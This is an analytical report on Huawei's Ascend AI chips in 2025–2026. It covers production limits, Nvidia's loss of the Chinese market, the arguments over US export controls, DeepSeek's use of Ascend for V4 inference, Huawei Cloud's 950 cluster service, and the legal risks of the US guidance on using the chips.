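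Huawei aimed to ship about 750,000 of its newer 950PR chips in 2026, mostly in the second half, according to the Reuters sources cited by TrendForce. Their combined peak 8-bit performance would equal that of about 380,000 H100s. But in September Xu said that the quantity of 950PRs on the market was "not very large". The 950DT was still in testing, and he expected volume supply at the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

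#### Yield and memory

Yield, the share of manufactured chips that work, is one limit on output. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that Huawei had raised the yield of its latest AI chips to nearly 40%, from about 20% a year earlier. Huawei loses more 910Cs in assembly, because each needs two good dies and both have to survive packaging. Allen's industry sources said that about 75% of the packaged chips worked. If the 40% refers to single dies, 100 dies give 40 good ones, which make 20 packages, of which 15 work. At a die yield of 20%, 100 dies would give seven or eight finished chips.

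High-bandwidth memory may be the tighter limit. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei had access to 13 million stacks bought before the December 2024 ban, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each. Once those stacks run out, Huawei depends on Chinese memory. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis expected CXMT, China's largest maker of memory for computers, to produce about two million stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 910Cs. Huawei designed its own memory for the 950 series, but a Chinese factory still has to make it. The cheaper, slower memory it designed for the 950PR may be easier to manufacture, which would explain how Huawei could plan for 750,000 of these chips.

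Demand is growing faster. Liao expects six or seven Chinese laboratories to train models of 10 to 40 trillion parameters within two years, on clusters of about 200,000 to 256,000 chips each. Those clusters would need 1.2 to 1.8 million chips in total, not counting the chips needed to serve customers. Xu told the same journalists that supply, not demand, now held Ascend back. He expected the world's supply of AI hardware to catch up with demand around 2029, and China's somewhat later.

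### Nvidia's position in China

Nvidia's sales in China depended on both the US and Chinese governments. In April 2025 the United States began to require a licence to export the H20 chip, which stopped exports. In August it agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue, but Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip, citing security concerns. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has about six times the H20's computing power, if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

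The policy change did not restore Nvidia's position. By June 2026 analysts expected Huawei and another Chinese chip designer, Cambricon, to dominate China's AI server market, according to Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (2026).

In September, Xu went further and said that Ascend's share in China "should already have exceeded" Nvidia's, judging by the data Huawei could collect, but that Nvidia's share was hard to measure. Later reports, such as IT Reseller's *Huawei soll seine KI-Cluster nun weltweit vermieten*, repeated the claim as fact.

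The claim is plausible for new sales, since Nvidia was selling very little through official channels. It is less certain for the chips already installed in China, which include A100s, A800s, H800s and H20s bought over several years. Xu did not say whether he meant the number of chips, their computing power or their price. Huawei could lead in the number of chips but trail in computing power, because an H800 or H200 is more powerful than a 910C.

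### What the export controls achieve

Chris McGuire, a former US official at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the controls work because they keep Chinese computing scarce. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), he uses Huawei's roadmap and estimates of its production to project that the company's total computing power will fall from about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, as Nvidia improves its chips faster and makes far more of them.

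Huang, by contrast, called the controls a failure in May 2025, because they had taken customers from Nvidia and pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips. On this view, the United States gave Huawei a protected market, which brought it revenue and software developers.

The two arguments partly concern different rules, so both can be right. Controls on chip-making equipment and memory limit what Huawei can produce. Only controls on finished chips can protect its market, because they remove its strongest competitor.

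The production figures support McGuire on scarcity. By Xu's own account, Huawei sells everything it can make and still cannot meet demand in China. But the export controls are only one cause of the shortage. Memory and optical parts are in short supply worldwide, and the Chinese government kept out Nvidia's H20 chips when Washington was willing to allow their sale. McGuire's percentages also depend on uncertain production estimates, though even doubling Huawei's output would leave it at about a tenth of Nvidia's.

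Huang is right that Huawei gained customers. ByteDance and Alibaba, which would once have bought mainly from Nvidia, are among the companies planning to use the 950PR. Liao said the software gap with CUDA had narrowed greatly over the previous 18 months, partly because developers of the newest models now write programs in new languages that are less tied to Nvidia. As more customers use Ascend, Huawei gets more help with such work.

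But protection adds little to Huawei's sales while the company is selling every chip it can produce. If Nvidia could sell freely in China tomorrow, Chinese companies would probably gain computing power at first while leaving few Ascend chips unsold. Huawei would have more to lose once its supply catches up with demand, which Xu does not expect before 2029.

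## April to December 2026: DeepSeek V4, the Ascend 950 and sales abroad

### DeepSeek V4 on Ascend chips

DeepSeek released a preview of V4, its next major model after V3 and R1, on 24 April 2026. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as R1. V4-Flash is smaller and cheaper to run. Within hours, Huawei engineers explained in a livestream how they had adapted V4 to Ascend chips. Chow and Chen report in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that Huawei said its entire line of supernodes could run the model.

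When R1 came out in January 2025, only Nvidia's CUDA could run it properly on the first day. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis by Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), found that both CUDA and Huawei's CANN could run V4 properly on its first day. Chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, at first gave each user only one or two tokens per second, and AMD's engineers needed about a month to raise throughput a hundredfold.

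Shan and colleagues took their own measurements of the Nvidia and AMD chips, but for Ascend they relied largely on Huawei's documents and left a direct comparison for a later article. They therefore provide good evidence that V4 worked on Ascend from the start, but not that it ran as fast there as on Nvidia's chips.

V4's design suits chips with slow or scarce memory. Some of its layers store one compressed entry in the KV cache for every 128 tokens of earlier text. Others store one for every four tokens and read only the entries most relevant to the next word. For a text of a million tokens, this shrinks the cache about fiftyfold, so the chip reads much less data at each decode step. Shan and colleagues think DeepSeek designed the model partly for inference on Ascend.

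When DeepSeek released V4, it warned that the model would have throughput problems on DeepSeek's own service until the second half of 2026, when Huawei's 950PR supernodes would "ship at scale". Part of that service had run on Huawei chips since the first day.

Huawei Cloud could also host V4, because DeepSeek published the model's weights. But *Huawei is building an open agentic cloud* (Gibson, 2026), a detailed account of Huawei Cloud's announcements that September, mentions no DeepSeek model and no price per token. It describes Agentic MaaS, a service that lets developers use models from several companies without installing them. The company that demonstrated its model at the event was MiniMax, another Chinese developer. The announcements therefore do not show whether Huawei Cloud sells V4 or the later V4.1, or at what price.

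### The Ascend 950 AI Cluster Service

Zhou Yuefeng, Huawei Cloud's chief executive, presented the AI Cluster Service in September 2026. It opened to customers in China on 30 September and abroad on 30 November. Customers rent computing power on linked Ascend 950 chips instead of buying tokens.

The system behind the service links 1,024 chips through the Unified Bus, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). Its peak performance is one million TFLOPS in FP8, about the same as 500 of Nvidia's H100s, and two million in a 4-bit format. All the chips can address 256 terabytes of memory, or about 250 gigabytes per chip. A 950 has only 128 or 144 gigabytes attached, so the total presumably includes the CPUs' memory. TechNode does not give the price or the smallest part of a cluster that a customer can rent.

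Huawei Cloud says the service supports more than 40 days of stable training and recovers from a fault within 10 minutes. One failed chip can stop a whole training run, so engineers save the state of the model at intervals and restart from the last copy. Ten-minute recoveries would take up 0.7% of the time with one failure a day and 17% with one an hour, and work done since the last copy would have to be repeated. Huawei Cloud's announcement does not include a failure rate. "Stable" could mean 40 days without a fault or 40 days in which the system repaired every fault. The second is more likely, given the emphasis on recovery.

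Huawei Cloud also claims 20% higher token throughput than its previous-generation computing service, which it attributes to better scheduling, caching and algorithms. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) repeats the figure without naming a model or saying whether the comparison is per chip. A 20% gain per chip would be respectable, since the 950 has less raw 8-bit computing power than the 910C.

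A bigger number came from Hu Yuhai, the president of Huawei's public cloud business, in June. Hu said Huawei Cloud had reached 5 million tokens per second on a cluster of a thousand cards, according to China Daily's *Huawei Cloud champions public cloud as key to AI* (2026). That is 5,000 tokens per second per card, but the article specifies neither the model nor the kind of token:

- If Hu meant input tokens, the figure is unremarkable. A 910C processed 5,655 per second in the 2025 tests with R1.
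- If Hu meant output tokens, it is more than two and a half times the 1,943 per second that a 910C generated in those tests, although a smaller model could account for the difference.
- If the total includes cached input, it reveals little about the chips, which do not process those tokens again.

Counting input tokens as well as output tokens can greatly inflate throughput. An AI agent working through a large set of documents might send 98,000 tokens and get 1,000 back, which would make the combined count 99 times the output alone.

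Customers also need to know which version of the 950 they are renting. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, found many variants of the 950PR and 950DT that differ in core count and memory size. Only some of the dies and memory stacks meet the full specification, so Huawei sorts both by quality and puts weaker memory with weaker processors. Nvidia sorts only its processors. The 950PR that Shan and Patel tested had 28 cores for multiplying matrices and the full 128 gigabytes of memory.

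### DeepSeek's own use of Ascend

On 30 September, the day Huawei Cloud's new service opened in China, DeepSeek published Ascend versions of several of its programming tools. Most are kernels, the short routines that do a model's heavy computation on a chip. For example, DeepGEMM multiplies matrices, DeepEP exchanges tokens between experts on different chips, and FlashMLA computes attention. DeepSeek also added Ascend support to TileLang, one of the newer kernel languages less tied to Nvidia.

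Shan and Patel think this release reflects an exchange between the two companies, because DeepSeek cannot buy all the computing power it needs and Huawei has no leading AI laboratory of its own to show that its chips can handle the best models. They expect DeepSeek to use mainly Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027.

On 1 December, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the system that serves V4.1 Flash to its customers on Ascend 950 chips. The licence lets anyone use the code commercially, including Huawei Cloud and its competitors. The published version handles only offline inference, according to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Offline inference processes batches of prompts collected in advance, so a cloud provider would still have to add the parts that handle live requests.

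DeepSeek also released figures from two hours of live operation, during which requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens. The median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens per second, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

The short wait was possible because most of the input was already in the cache. At the prefill speed of a 910C running R1, one chip would need about 17 seconds to process 98,000 new tokens. To finish in 277 milliseconds, more than 60 chips would have to split a single request with no loss of efficiency. V4.1 Flash is a lighter model on a newer chip, so the real number would be lower, but few services could dedicate so much hardware to each request.

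The output speed is harder to discount, since every token of an answer has to be generated. It is nearly five times the target Huawei Cloud set for its own model service in 2025, which was one token every 35 milliseconds. But part of the difference must come from the model, so the two figures do not measure how much Huawei's chips have improved. DeepSeek also chose which two hours of data to publish.

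According to Chu, the company calculated that each card earned 118 yuan (about $17.60) an hour at its off-peak prices. That is a little more than the roughly 100 yuan an hour that a fully used 910C could have earned running R1 at SiliconFlow's prices in February 2025. At 118 yuan an hour all year, a card would bring in about a million yuan.

#### Who owns the machines

As far as is known, none of these results came from Huawei Cloud's service. Chu identifies DeepSeek's machines as 950DT systems but does not name their owner. According to a leaked transcript discussed in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026), DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July 2026 that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips. An allocation could consist of chips that DeepSeek bought, rented or received through a government programme.

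Cunningham estimates that 16,000 chips running mostly V4-Flash could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day, including input. He puts demand for DeepSeek's paid services at 3 to 10 trillion, so those chips could plausibly handle all of the paid traffic. But the demand figure is an estimate based on DeepSeek's revenue and prices, and it excludes the free chatbot.

DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to a Bloomberg report cited in ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). That would be as many chips as in 156 of the clusters behind Huawei Cloud's new service. Huawei Cloud has a data centre in the same region, at Ulanqab, but ServerNews does not connect it with DeepSeek's project.

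### Training on Ascend

Ascend's record in training is weaker. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Ascend chips, with encouragement from the Chinese authorities. Persistent technical problems prevented a successful run, even with Huawei's engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference.

In June 2026 a team from Huawei and three research institutes in Shenzhen announced that it had completed post-training of V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs (Feng, 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*). Pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, trains a model on trillions of tokens of text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and carry out particular tasks. The team changed all 1.6 trillion parameters, whereas cheaper methods adjust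 only a small part of a model.

Training takes much more memory than inference. Training software commonly keeps about 16 bytes per parameter, for the parameter itself, the correction to it and a running record of past corrections. V4-Pro therefore needs about 26 terabytes, not counting intermediate results. A thousand 910Cs have about 128 terabytes of memory, so the model fits, but the chips have to exchange corrections constantly.

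The announcement, a social media post by the Shenzhen government, is evidence that the 910C can complete such a run. Feng's article does not report how long the run took, how often it failed or whether the model improved. DeepSeek was not among the institutions named, and post-training a finished model would not have solved the problem DeepSeek reportedly had in 2025.

According to Cunningham, Reuters reported that DeepSeek used Ascend chips for some of V4's training, but it is unclear for which stage. Cunningham notes that much of post-training consists of generating and scoring answers, which is close to ordinary inference. He finds no proof that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Huawei chips, and thinks the company still reserves Nvidia hardware for its most important runs.

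The best evidence for pre-training on Chinese chips comes from Meituan, a food delivery company. Meituan says it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. It did not name the chip, but Cunningham infers from the chip's small memory that it was the 910B or a similar chip. If so, Ascend chips can pre-train a very large model, although LongCat scores below the leading systems and Meituan did not disclose how efficiently the chips worked.

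Cunningham's estimates also explain why Ascend does better at inference than at training. Nvidia's GB300 has about twice the memory speed of a 950DT and produces about three times as many tokens. In training, which depends more on arithmetic and on synchronizing thousands of chips, he puts the GB300 eight to ten times ahead.

By the same estimates, the training Huawei Cloud claims would fall well short of pre-training a leading model. Cunningham calculates that 50,000 950DTs would need about 49 days to pre-train a model like Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model from Moonshot AI. At that rate, a single 1,024-chip cluster would take more than six years. Forty days on one cluster is enough to post-train a large model or train a much smaller one.

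### Customers abroad

IT Reseller, drawing on a report in The Register, says demand for the 950 service is strong in Southeast Asia and the United Arab Emirates. Eric Xu attributed this to customers wanting more than one supplier of AI hardware. IT Reseller also mentions speculation that Russia could benefit, because sanctions prevent it from buying American AI chips. The article names no customers, so the evidence for strong demand comes mostly from Huawei.

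Huawei Cloud may take longer to offer the Ascend 950 in Latin America. In June 2026 Mark Chen, president of Huawei Cloud Latin America, confirmed that the company was studying whether to use the chip in its services there. He gave no timeline and said deployment in China was "still in the early stages" (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*).

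Huawei can serve foreign customers with chips that stay in China. In mid-November a cluster of 950DTs for such customers began operating in Shantou, on China's southern coast, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by ServerNews. The project cost 1 billion yuan (about $150 million) and stands at a landing station for China Telecom's undersea cables. Users abroad send in their text, the chips process it, and the answers go back through the cables. Chinese companies call this business exporting tokens.

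Huawei and several other Chinese companies set up the project, but Guangdong Tianyima Information Industry operates it, so it is separate from Huawei Cloud's own service. Customers of either may hesitate to send confidential data to China. Chips at Shantou also do not ease the shortage in China.

New US rules may increase demand for Ascend abroad. On 19 November, eleven days before Huawei Cloud's launch, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop buyers using data centres in third countries to get around its export controls. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim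 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Huawei Cloud had set its launch date in September, so the launch was not a response to the rule. But the rule makes Nvidia's chips harder to get in Southeast Asia, where Huawei reports strong demand, and it closes off an alternative for Chinese companies that rented them there. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the rule would hurt China's AI industry in the short term but speed up the development of domestic chips, according to ServerNews.

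### The US guidance on using Ascend chips

Foreign customers of Huawei's chips also face a legal risk. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), issued on 13 May, warned companies that Ascend chips had probably been developed or made in violation of US export controls, so using them "risks violating" those controls and could lead to enforcement action. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns That Using Huawei AI Chip ‘Anywhere’ Breaks Its Rules* (2025) reported that any use "anywhere in the world" was a violation, which is a stronger claim than the guidance makes.

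General Prohibition 10 forbids people to deal in an item if they know that someone has broken, or is about to break, the export rules in connection with it. This includes buying, selling, financing, storing, lending and using the item, according to the law firm Freshfields. Another firm, Crowell & Moring, notes that the BIS guidance also applies to companies outside the United States. By publishing it, BIS put companies everywhere on notice that the chips were probably illegal (Lichtenbaum, 2025, *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*), so a customer can hardly claim ignorance.

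The guidance names the 910B, the 910C and a model called the 910D, but not the 950, which Huawei had not yet released. The list is illustrative, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, and the guidance covers all Chinese chips above the performance limits in the US rules. Under those rules, a chip's performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value, and the main limit is 4,800. The 950 performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives 8,000, so it appears to be covered.

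Renting Ascend 950s removes only part of the risk. The customer does not buy, import or store a chip, but a company that runs its own model on them is quite plausibly using the chips. Buying tokens is probably safer, because the operator runs the chips and the customer receives only text. A company that needs American chips or software is also more exposed to BIS than one that has no business with the United States.

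It is unclear whether BIS still stood by the guidance in December 2026. Even if BIS withdrew it, some risk would remain, because the guidance only explains how BIS interprets General Prohibition 10, which is itself part of the export regulations.

The Chinese government denounced the guidance and invoked its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, according to Freshfields. A multinational could therefore get into trouble in the United States for using Ascend chips, and in China for refusing to use them on American instructions.
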